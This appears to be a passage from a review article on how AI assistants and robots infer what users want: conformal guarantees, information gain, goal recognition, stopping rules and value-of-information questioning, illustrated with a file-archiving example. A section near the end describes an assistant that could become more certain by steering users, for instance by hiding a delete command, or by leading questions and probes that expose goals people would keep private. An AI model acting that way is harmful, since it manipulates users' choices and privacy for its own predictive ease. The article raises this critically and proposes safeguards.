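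In *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) turn the prediction set into a clarifying question for chatbots that choose from a fixed list of user intentions. If the set contains too many intentions, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase or passes them to a human. They recommend never offering more than seven intentions. This solves a practical problem with large sets, but a user who has to rephrase has not yet benefited from the guarantee.

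Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues extend the idea to whole conversations, including a guarantee that a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions. Their method adds a setting that controls how cautious the system is, then finds the lowest value that worked often enough in past cases. With 19 past conversations and a 90% target, that value must lead the chatbot to ask enough questions in at least 18 of them. Someone must first judge what counts as "enough" in each conversation, which is as hard as finding out what the user wanted.

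### What the rate leaves out

A system can achieve a 90% rate over all requests and still do much worse for some people. If the set contains the right reading 95% of the time for users who make 80% of the requests, and 70% of the time for everyone else, the overall rate is 90%. The same can happen across kinds of request, with a higher rate for routine filing than for unusual deletions.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. But at a 90% target, a group needs at least nine past requests before the method can rule anything out, and at 99% it needs 99. New users therefore have too few past requests for an individual guarantee. Den Hengst and colleagues describe *adaptive* methods that give harder requests larger sets, but these also increase the average set size.

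The ranking argument also fails if future requests stop resembling past ones. Users may shorten their instructions once they learn that the assistant will ask, or the company may replace the model. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues recalibrated their robot after retraining it. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to about 74% even when the questions stayed the same and only the context around them changed.

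Online versions keep adjusting the threshold as requests arrive. For example, the assistant could lower its probability threshold by 0.009 after every miss and raise it by 0.001 after every success. These changes cancel out when one request in ten is a miss, so the long-run success rate approaches 90% even if the requests change. The assistant may still make many errors in a row.

A more serious problem is that the assistant has to detect when it has misread a request. If users keep two out of three misread results without complaint, as in the earlier example of 100 requests, the assistant detects only a third of its misreadings. It would settle at a detected rate of 10% of requests, while the true rate would be 30%.

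No threshold can include a reading the assistant never considered. Suppose two of the 19 past users wanted their files compressed, but the assistant had considered only archiving and deletion. Both requests would score 1, so the 18th smallest score would also be 1. The assistant would then keep every reading on its list and still misread users who want compression.

An option such as "none of the above" helps only if the model gives it enough probability when it applies. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) shows the drawback of a short list of options. In it, robots look for an object that a person has described and can ask for confirmation. Two conformal methods beat both KnowNo and the model's stated confidence at every number of simulated questions, but one of them considered only the five most likely objects, which limited how much it could gain from more questions.

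Finally, the basic guarantee treats all errors equally, whether an assistant deletes files the user wanted to keep or archives files they wanted to delete. *Conformal risk control* instead assigns each error a loss and keeps the average loss below a chosen limit. The designer could set the loss at 1 for the wrongful deletion and 0.1 for the wrongful archiving. Lidard and colleagues' method can limit several risks at once, such as the rate of failure and the rate of asking for help. These limits also apply on average, so an assistant could stay well within them even if one user in a thousand lost a year's work.

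## How does a system choose the most informative question or observation?

Conformal prediction can show an assistant that several readings of a request are still possible, but it doesn't identify the question that would best separate them. Suppose the file assistant considers four readings equally likely: archive only the drafts, archive the whole folder, delete only the drafts, or delete the whole folder. If it asks "archive or delete?", either answer will leave two readings. If it asks "should I delete the whole folder?", a yes will leave one reading, but a no will leave three.

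*Active sensing* means choosing questions, observations or actions for what they will reveal about a person's goal. A common way to compare the options is by *information gain*, the amount by which the system expects the entropy of its belief to fall:

$$\text{IG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, H(b_{q,r})$$

Here $b$ is the current belief, $r$ is a possible reply to question $q$, and $b_{q,r}$ is the belief after that reply. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. One bit (0.69 nats) is the uncertainty between two equally likely readings, so the assistant starts with 2 bits.

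| Question | Expected uncertainty after the reply | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the readings two and two | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Splits them one and three | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Splits them two and two, but one reply in ten is wrong | 1 + 0.47 = 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The question that splits the possibilities evenly is best only if users can answer it reliably. If more than about 3% of their answers to it are wrong, the assistant would learn more from the lopsided question, provided users always answer that one correctly.

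Information gain also counts progress that the assistant may not be able to use. If the assistant had to act after a single reliable reply, either question would give it a 50% chance of choosing the right reading. The even split is better only if the assistant can ask again. Two questions are then always enough, while starting with the lopsided question takes 2.25 on average.

### Choosing where to look

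The same calculation applies to observations. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes an observer who can place one monitor on a map to find out which of two destinations someone is heading for. A monitor placed where the best routes to both overlap will almost certainly go off, so the observer will learn almost nothing from it.

A monitor placed on only one of the routes is more informative. Suppose someone heading for the first destination passes it 80% of the time, and someone heading for the second passes it 10% of the time. If the observer starts at 50/50, an alarm raises the probability of the first destination to 89%, and silence lowers it to 18%. The expected information gain is 0.40 bits. The monitor stays silent 55% of the time, so an observer who ignored silence would lose much of this information.

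Amato and Baisero introduced this kind of problem in 2019 as *active goal recognition*. Their observer had to balance gathering information against a task of its own, and they set its rewards by hand. Zhang and colleagues give the observer no other task and reward it for becoming confident. They can't reward it directly for its belief in the true goal, because it doesn't know which goal is true. So they use the expected value of that belief under the observer's own probabilities, $\sum_g b(g)^2$. This is 0.5 for a 50/50 belief and 0.82 for a 90/10 belief.

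One experiment tested several observers on a grid with walls, where a software agent walked to one of three possible goals. The agent had private preferences about its route, so its path could look inefficient. An observer succeeded if it ended up more than 50% sure of the true goal. In the hardest condition, the grid was large and the agent started far away. Of two observers that learned only from what they saw, one moved at random and succeeded in 12% of tasks, while the other searched for the agent and then followed it, and succeeded in 16%.

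The other two observers also learned from seeing nobody. One moved towards the agent's most likely position and succeeded in 60% of tasks. The other planned its moves by simulating possible futures, but it succeeded in only 30%. On large grids it looked only about four moves ahead on average, which was often too few to reach a point where it would see the agent. When the agent started nearby on the same grid, planning succeeded in 86% of tasks and the simpler rule in 80%, although with 50 tasks in each condition that difference could easily be chance.

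Much of the improvement came from better inference. When Zhang and colleagues gave both kinds of inference the same observations, the kind that learned from absences did better in every condition. A designer may therefore gain more by improving how a system interprets evidence than by giving it a sophisticated way to choose what to observe.

### Making a person's next move more revealing

A system can also change the situation so that the person's next action distinguishes between their possible goals. Some people with severe motor impairments control a robot arm with a joystick or switches in a headrest. These controls can move the arm in only one or two ways at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. If two cups stand side by side at the same height, a command to raise the arm gives no clue about which one the user wants, but a command to move it sideways does.

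Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built a robot arm that, when the user presses a button, switches to the control mode that should reveal most about the user's goal. The system scores each direction of movement by simulating where a short command would take the arm and how far apart the probabilities of the goals would then be. It adds up the scores for the directions in each mode and selects the mode with the highest total. The user still decides which way to move, and the robot gives more help as it becomes more confident of the goal.

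Eight people tried the system on reaching and pouring tasks. With the headrest, they pressed significantly fewer buttons than when they did all the mode switching themselves. With the joystick, they made fewer manual switches, but the extra presses to request help offset the reduction. The system didn't make them significantly faster with either interface. They completed 92.5% of trials with the new system and 97.9% without it. That difference could be due to chance in such a small study. However, the most revealing mode isn't necessarily the one the user needs next, and in some trials participants left the selected mode immediately without giving a command in it.

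A robot can also gather information on its own initiative, without waiting for a request as the arm did. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues planned an autonomous car's actions to maximise the expected information gain about a human driver's internal state. Such a car might, for example, edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there makes room.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, adapted that method as a baseline for their own. Their robots try to bring people to *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. The formal definition starts by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

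$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\bigl(\bar{\pi}_i(a \mid s),\ \bar{\pi}_j(a \mid s)\bigr)$$

In this formula, $\bar{\pi}_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that someone with goal $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, averaged over the ways of pursuing that goal that the robot's user model includes. $D$ is any symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. A situation is a critical decision point if $M$ exceeds a threshold the designer chooses. The action probabilities can also depend on the history of the interaction, if it is available.

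For example, a person making a salad and a person making a stew both begin by fetching vegetables. Once everything is on the table, one puts the kale in a bowl and the other puts it in a pan, so $M$ is high at that moment.

Unlike information gain, $M$ doesn't depend on what the robot currently believes. Ghose and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a robot that follows its current uncertainty may keep exploring situations that are unlikely to reveal the true goal. But a disagreement between two goals the robot has ruled out counts as much as one between the two it is still considering. This drawback may not have affected their cooking robot, whose planner compared the goals suggested by past actions with those suggested by possible future ones.

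In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. The robot looks four actions ahead and weighs how much a sequence would reveal about the meal against how useful it would be across many recipes. For example, it might fetch a spoon, which many of the meals need. That leaves the person fewer all-purpose jobs, so they have to do something more specific.

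The simulated person followed a correct sequence for each recipe, and the average meal took 18.7 steps. In two further trials with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the person. The table gives the number of extra steps.

| Robot's method | Simulation (average) | Smoothie, real robot | Parfait, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards critical decision points, using the history | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
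| Maximises information gain | 7.0 | 7 | 8 |
| Steers towards critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Updates its belief and helps with the likeliest goal | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In the simulation, the robot using the full method typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The robot that maximised information gain tended to commit too early. For instance, it fetched an onion while its partner was making a kale and tomato smoothie.

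This result isn't strong evidence against information gain as a measure. The version of it that Ghose and colleagues tested rewarded actions that fitted the most likely recipe, while their own method favoured actions that fitted many recipes. Their method performed worse when either half was removed, so its success came partly from cautious helping.

The second task was hide-and-seek. The hider had a secret route, and the robot seeker could see it only some of the time. The seeker showed itself to make the hider turn and move towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In four simulated environments, this strategy caught the hider faster than exploring at random or chasing it. With real robots, the strategy took 27 time steps on average, compared with about 66 for random exploration and 51 for chasing.

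A researcher also controlled the hider in the real trials and followed a route from the robot's own list. The study therefore shows that the planning works when its user model is right, but not how it would work with ordinary people. Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal. They also assume that people can't skip a turn, but an undecided cook could defeat the steering by waiting.

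### Choosing what to ask

Questions can reveal a goal more directly than actions, but there are far more questions to choose from. In *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) narrow the choice by looking at what the assistant needs to know to act. Language models often act through tools, which are functions with named parameters. For example, a tool for sending texts may need a phone number and a message.

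If a user asks to text Maya and the contact list has two numbers for her, the phone number is uncertain. If the user asks to call "Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, nothing is missing, even though the name alone is ambiguous. Suri and colleagues' system, SAGE-Agent, uses such details as follows:

1. A language model proposes possible tool calls and marks the parameters it doesn't know.
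2. The agent gives each known parameter a certainty of 1, and each missing one a certainty of 1/n if it has n possible values. If the possible values are unlimited, the certainty is close to zero. Multiplying these numbers gives a score for the whole call.
3. If no call scores high enough, the language model writes several questions, each linked to the parameters it would settle.
4. The agent estimates how much each question would raise the score of the best call, and subtracts a penalty for every earlier question about the same parameters.
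5. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no question is worth enough.

The expected improvement in step 4 is a simple form of the value of information. By this measure, the two reliable questions about the folder are equally good, because each would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 25% to 50%.

The 1/n rule keeps doubt about the request separate from the language model's confidence in its own answers, which is often poorly calibrated. But it leaves out what the assistant knows about the user. Maya's two numbers get 50% each even if the user has always texted the same one. The scores therefore reflect how many options remain more than how likely the user is to want each one.

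Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on tasks such as editing documents and booking travel, with a language model simulating the user. The table gives the results for ambiguous requests when all the agents used GPT-4o. Coverage is the share of tool calls with the correct parameters.

| Agent | Coverage | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Agent that chooses questions by the entropy of possible replies | 45.6% | 3.42 |
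| Agent prompted to look for ambiguity before acting | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Agent whose prompt includes details of the tools | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Suri and colleagues report 7–39% higher coverage with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. These coverage gains are relative, and equal about 4 to 17 percentage points. The drop in questions is the clearer result, because the 4-point coverage lead over the strongest competitor is small compared with the variation in the scores. Describing the tools in the prompt was also enough to achieve most of the gain over the standard agent.

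SAGE-Agent also asked about one question per task when the request already contained everything it needed. The penalty for asking about the same parameters again cut the number of questions by 18–27%, while the accuracy measures changed by less than 3%. However, the penalty could be harmful if the user's first reply was a mistake, because the agent would have less reason to check that reply.

A robot that helps people with everyday tasks also has to decide whether to speak. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot for people with cognitive impairments such as dementia. As the person makes tea or washes their hands, the robot can wait, ask about the action they just took, or tell them the next step. In simulations, it asked 68% fewer questions than a robot that always asked. The robot that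 always asked had 3% higher accuracy for the person's goal and 7% higher for their next action, so most of its extra questions added little. But asking selectively was only 1% better at identifying the goal than a method that never asked, even with the noisiest sensors.

### A general question, a specific one, or none

An assistant can be equally unsure what two users will choose but need to ask them different questions. Suppose the file assistant gives each user a 50% chance of wanting a folder archived. It has never worked with the first user, but knows that half of all users always archive and the other half always delete. It has seen the second user archive 50 folders and delete another 50.

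Asking "do you usually archive or delete old files?" would give the assistant one bit of information about the first user and help with every later request. It would reveal almost nothing about the second, who would answer "it depends". If that user archives unfinished projects and deletes finished ones, a question about the situation, such as "is this project finished?", would be better.

An and colleagues propose choosing a question based on the source of the uncertainty. A home assistant whose prediction comes mainly from other people's habits could ask whether the user generally likes the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it has data on the user's habits but not on what the user is doing, it could ask whether they are working at a screen. If the uncertainty comes from a temporarily unreliable sensor, waiting for another reading may be better than interrupting the user.

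The second user's choices might also depend on nothing that the assistant could learn. Information gain can allow for this, because it also equals the uncertainty about the reply minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the goal:

$$\text{IG}(q) = H(r) - \sum_g b(g)\,H(r \mid g)$$

If someone would answer "archive or delete?" at random whatever their goal, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. A system that asked about whatever was hardest to predict would keep asking this person. An and colleagues suggest gathering more evidence only while it reduces the uncertainty. After that, the assistant could alternate between acceptable options, choose the one easiest to undo, or ask only when a lot is at stake.

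The hard part is deciding why a user seems inconsistent. An assistant that doesn't record whether projects are finished would treat the second user's choices as random, and might stop just before asking the one question whose answer would explain them.

### When probing changes the person

Everything so far assumes that the system's question or action doesn't change the person's goal. Zhang and colleagues make this explicit in their model, where the person doesn't know about the observer and isn't affected by it. That assumption may hold when a system monitors someone on a map, but it often won't when the system asks a user a question.

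The wording of a question can suggest the answer. The robot that Idrees and colleagues designed guesses what action a person just took and asks them to confirm it. Its model assumes that people answer correctly 99% of the time, so if it is 60% sure that someone has turned on the tap, a "yes" raises this to 99.3%. But if people also say yes to 30% of its wrong guesses, because agreeing is easier than trying to remember, a "yes" should raise the probability to only 83%. The robot would be overconfident mostly because it asked a leading question and treated the reply as independent evidence.

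A question can also lead someone to form the preference it asks about, as may have happened to some shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study. If an undecided user answers "archive or delete?" by picking the first option, the assistant records a gain of 1 bit, just as it would if the user had already had a preference. If it had asked "delete or archive?", it might have become equally certain that the user preferred to delete.

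People often need help making up their minds. When an assistant gives this help, it should treat the user's reply as a recent decision that they may want to revisit. The assistant's choice of examples also influences what the user decides.

The more worrying possibility is that a system makes people easier to predict instead of understanding them. If its probing can't affect anyone's goal and its user model is right, a system that updates by Bayes' rule can expect to become more certain only by learning something. If it can influence people, it can also become more certain by changing what they want or do. Suppose half of users want to delete their old files and half want to archive them, but the assistant hides the delete command and 95% of all users archive. Its uncertainty about what a user will do falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, although it has learned nothing about what users want. A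 designer who rewards accurate predictions of behaviour would also be rewarding the assistant for hiding the command.

The cooking robot puts mild pressure on the person to commit to a meal earlier than they otherwise might, because it does the jobs that many recipes share. That is harmless if they have already chosen, as Ghose and colleagues assume, but someone still deciding might have preferred to keep their options open. The experiments couldn't detect this because the people in them were either simulated with fixed goals or played by the researchers. The hide-and-seek results also show that the method can work on someone trying to conceal their goal, so it could reveal what a person would rather keep private.

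Zheng and colleagues found that people reviewed less carefully after an assistant asked them questions. This is some evidence that an assistant's questions change people's later behaviour, but the experiment didn't test whether the questions changed anyone's goals.

Several safeguards could give people more control over the probing. Gopinath and Argall told participants why the robot would choose a control mode, let them decide when to request it, and allowed them to switch back at any time. An and colleagues suggest letting users limit the number of questions, postpone them, or name situations in which the assistant must not interrupt. They also want assistants to say what a suggestion is based on, such as "mostly patterns from other users", so that people can correct a false assumption. These safeguards don't remove the influence of a leading question that the user agrees to answer.

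A designer could test for that influence by varying the order of the options between users. If "archive or delete?" and "delete or archive?" produce different proportions of each answer, the order is affecting the replies. The designer could also have the assistant ask no questions about some requests. If it predicts people's choices well after questioning them but badly when they choose without being questioned, it may have learned mainly how they respond to its questions.

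## When should a system stop gathering evidence and act?

An assistant can nearly always ask another question or wait for another clue, so it needs a *stopping rule*, a condition under which it stops gathering evidence and acts. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the classic stopping rule in the 1940s for quality control in factories. Inspectors who tested items one at a time could often judge a batch after testing far fewer items than a fixed sample size required.

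Suppose the file assistant starts at 50/50 between archiving and deletion. Each clue from the user's behaviour points to the right reading 70% of the time, and the clues are independent. A clue for archiving multiplies the odds on archiving by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a clue for deletion divides them by the same amount. The odds therefore depend only on how many more clues favour one reading than the other. If the assistant acts when that difference reaches four, the odds on the favoured reading are (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1, which is 96.7% confidence.

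Since the assistant always stops at a lead of exactly four, it is always 96.7% confident when it stops, and it is right 96.7% of the time. Each clue moves the lead towards the right reading by an average of 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). The final lead averages 3.74 in that direction, because it is occasionally four in the wrong direction, so the assistant needs about 9.3 clues on average (3.74 / 0.4). An assistant that fixed the number of clues in advance and followed the majority would need 19 for the same accuracy. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

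Stopping when the evidence looks good does not distort the assistant's belief, although a scientist who keeps collecting data until a result looks significant will report too many false discoveries. The assistant's belief already reflects every clue it has seen, and its decision to stop depends only on those clues. Any sequence that ends with four more clues for archiving than for deletion is 29.6 times as probable if the user wants archiving as if they want deletion, whether it contains 4 clues or 40. The assistant therefore learns nothing more about the user from when it stopped.

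This argument depends on the user model being right. If the clues are really only 60% reliable, the assistant still stops at a lead of four and reports 96.7% confidence, but it is right just 83.5% of the time. It would also need 13.4 clues on average instead of the 9.3 the model predicts, so a designer who recorded how many clues each decision took could notice the problem. Requiring a lead of six would raise its stated confidence to 99.4% and its accuracy to 91.9%. Someone who plants false clues can make the same rule much less accurate.

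### Why agreement between samples is not confidence

For assistants built on language models, the reliability of each clue is rarely known. A common substitute is to have the model answer the same request several times and stop once enough answers agree. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a widely used version, Adaptive-Consistency. It counts the votes for the two most frequent answers and calculates the probability that the leader would keep its majority if sampling continued forever.

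If the first four samples all favour archiving, this probability is 31/32, or 96.9%. Wald's test gives almost the same figure after a lead of four, but there it is the probability that the user wants archiving, whereas here it is the probability that the model would go on favouring archiving. Wald's clues come from the user, while these samples all come from one model reading one request. Taking more samples therefore gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but no new evidence about the user.

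The share of samples that agree on an answer doesn't give a confidence level for even the model's own tendencies. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (Corlay and Enttsel, 2026) considers a system that draws 32 samples and settles on an answer if more than 70% agree, which means at least 23. If the answer's long-run share is exactly 70%, the observed share lands above or below 70% about equally often, so the system settles on the answer about half the time. Drawing 1,024 samples doesn't help, because the system still settles on the answer 51% of the time.

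One solution is to choose an error rate first. If the system should accept an answer at most 5% of the time when that answer's long-run share is 70% or less, it must require 28 votes out of 32. It can stop at the fifth vote against an answer without changing the decision, because the answer can no longer reach 28. In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, stopping early reduced the number of samples needed by up to 62%.

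Corlay and Enttsel also designed a rule that checks after every sample. Each check is another chance to stop by mistake, so to keep the error rate at 4.9% over as many as 97 samples, they had to require a 99.1% probability that the long-run share exceeded 70% before stopping. This is consistent with the argument for Wald's test, because a Bayesian belief is calibrated on average over the cases its prior describes, while Corlay and Enttsel wanted an error limit that holds in the worst case, where the share is exactly at the threshold. When the true share was 85%, the sequential rule needed 45 samples on average, compared with 64 for a fixed-size rule with similar error rates that could also stop early. *CITE* (2026) offers another test for sampled answers, whose error rate holds whenever the sampling stops.

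All of these rules identify the answer the model favours, which can still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed the results of 53 graduate students who had models answer difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when prompted to reason step by step. These are older models and the questions were factual, but *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that agreement is also not a reliable sign of correctness when models work as agents. An assistant that misreads "clear out" because of a habit it learned in training would probably misread it the same way in most samples.

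### When mistakes differ in cost

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence does not settle whether to act, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the possible outcomes of the folder request have these values to the user:

| | User wanted archiving | User wanted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant archives | 10 | 6 |
| Assistant deletes | −100 | 10 |

If $p$ is the probability that the user wants archiving, the expected value of archiving is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$. The expected value of deleting is $-100p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 110p$. Deleting is better only if $p$ is below about 3.5%.

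An assistant that used Wald's test would delete once deletion led by four clues, when there was still a 3.3% chance that the user wanted archiving and that deleting would be a disaster. Deleting would then be worth only slightly more than archiving (6.4 versus 6.1), and the assistant would do much better to ask.

The *value of information* measures how much better. It is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a stopping rule for language models. The value of acting now on belief $b$ is that of the best available action:

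$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_g b(g)\,U(g,a)$$

Here $U(g,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to a user with goal $g$. A question $q$ with possible replies $r$ is then worth

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,V(b_{q,r}) - V(b).$$

The system asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. In the folder example, a perfectly reliable answer always leads to an outcome worth 10, so the question's value is 10 minus the value of acting now.

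| Chance that archiving is wanted | Uncertainty | Best action now | Expected value | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 bits | Archive | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 bit | Archive | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | Archive | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | Delete | 7.8 | 2.2 |

An answer from the user is worth three times as much at 5% as at 70%, even though the assistant is much less uncertain at 5%. At 70%, the assistant would archive without an answer, and the user loses only 4 if that is wrong. At 5%, the user probably wants deletion, but the assistant can't safely delete without checking.

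Suppose the time and annoyance of a question reduce the value of the outcome by 3. The assistant should then ask if the chance that the user wants archiving is between 2.7% and 25%, and otherwise act. A rule of acting at 85% confidence would get both main cases wrong. At 70%, the assistant would ask even though the answer isn't worth the interruption. At 5%, it would be 95% confident that the user wants deletion and would delete without asking, for an expected value of 4.5, compared with 6.2 for archiving and 7 for asking. Raising the threshold to 97% would prevent that deletion, but the assistant would then ask even when it was 90% sure the user wanted archiving and the answer was worth only 0.4.

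Real answers are less reliable, which widens the difference between the value of information and information gain. If users answer correctly 90% of the time, a question yields 0.46 bits when the chance that they want archiving is 70%, and only 0.12 bits when it is 5%. But at 70% the question is worth nothing, because even if the user answers "delete", the chance is still 21% and the assistant should still archive. At 5% the question is worth 2.9.

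A system that assesses the value of each question separately can also stop too soon. If the chance that the person wants archiving starts at 70%, two "delete" answers in a row would lower it to 2.8%, just enough to justify deletion. If the errors are independent, the two questions together are therefore worth about 0.2, although the first alone is worth nothing.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 if correct, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. As the penalty for asking a question rose from 0.01 to 0.10, the best confidence threshold for Gemini fell from 90% to 50%, so a threshold tuned for one penalty would have been wrong for another.

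The rule also lost at the two highest penalties for asking in that test. When the penalty was 0.20 per question, never asking scored 0 but the rule scored −0.96, so it led the models to ask questions that didn't help enough to offset the penalty. The rule may have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' beliefs were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses.

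### What miscalibration costs

Suppose the assistant estimates a 2% chance that the user wants archiving, but users want archiving in 10% of the requests where it makes that estimate. It values a perfect answer at 2.2, less than the 3 it would lose by asking, so it deletes without asking. It expects an average value of 7.8 but gets −1. If it had correctly estimated 10%, it would have asked and got 7. The low estimate makes deletion look safe and the question look unnecessary.

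A larger error can be harmless if it doesn't change the decision. If the assistant believes 70% and the truth is 60%, it expects 8.8 from archiving and gets 8.4, but archiving without asking is the right decision at either probability. Expected calibration error would still be higher for this 10-point gap than for the 8-point gap that led to the deletions. A designer who knows the stakes should therefore check calibration most carefully near the beliefs where the best decision changes. For an irreversible action, these are usually very low probabilities of disaster, which take many examples to check. If the assistant's true rate of unwanted deletions were 2%, about a third of samples of 50 requests would contain no unwanted deletions.

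### When people decide to ask

People seem to make a similar trade-off when someone asks them for something. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) explains their behaviour by expected regret, which is how much a person expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Expected regret equals the value of a perfect answer.

In their first experiment, 125 people chose how to respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. With eight drinks on offer, people asked more often if they didn't know which kind the customer preferred. With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. They tended to list all four instead, because the full list was short enough to make asking unnecessary.

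The second experiment used instructions, such as a friend asking for a pot from the cabinet when there are one, two or three cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The 118 participants rated how likely they would be to take each action, from 0 to 100. Going from no uncertainty to some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. Ratings for acting directly fell at both steps, by about 26 points and then 8. People were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, but this effect was smaller.

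Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether they know enough to act, using a soft threshold, and only then choose between actions. Their model fitted the first experiment better than versions that ignored either cost or uncertainty, but they didn't fit it to the second. In the second experiment, a random choice would go wrong half the time with two cabinets and two thirds of the time with three, so expected regret should have risen somewhat. Part of the fall in direct action with more cabinets may also come from the rating method, because someone willing to open any cabinet had to spread that willingness over more options.

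Both experiments used imagined situations, and neither varied the drawbacks of asking. In real life, a person may stay silent to avoid looking incompetent in front of a superior. An AI assistant has no such reason to hold back, though its questions still take up the user's time.

### Comparing asking with acting

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that makes this comparison for requests in ordinary language. It treats the conversation as an assistance game of the kind that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed. On ambiguous questions, it works as follows at each turn:

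1. A language model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user means. It scores from 0 to 10 how well each one fits the whole conversation, and the system rescales the scores into probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores how well it would serve a user with each intention. The average score, weighted by the probabilities and reduced by any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
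3. The model writes five clarifying questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intention, replies, updates the probabilities and scores the answer it would then give. The value of asking is the expected score minus the cost to the user of reading and writing the messages.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that getting an answer never lowers a system's expected reward if asking carries no penalty, the system updates correctly, and it can still choose any action it could have chosen before. This is because the system can always ignore the answer. The proof doesn't apply to a system with a wrong model of the user, which may misinterpret the answer.

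Their first task used ambiguous factual questions, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several film and television versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user with one meaning in mind and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant's first answer was final in one setting, while in the other the user could correct it up to five times. The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

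| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| Same system, maximising information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Same beliefs, asking until entropy is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Model that reasons and then asks or answers (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
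| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 2.4 | 0.449 | 4.3 | 0.507 |
| Model that answers immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR's clearest advantage here is that it asked fewer questions. The scores were close except for those of the fine-tuned model and the model that never asked, and ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR. The fine-tuned model had learned to ask questions that made one reference answer more probable, and those may not be the questions that would improve its own answer.

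With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when the first answer was final. The information-gain and entropy-threshold systems came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The comparisons with these two systems are the best evidence for the stopping rule itself, because all three systems form their beliefs in the same way.

In the second task, ADAPT, an assistant has to make breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of those preferences that the breakfast satisfies. All the methods in the next table used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and served people who were new to them.

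| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |
| REVOIR, given other people's preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples, judging whole lists of preferences | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |

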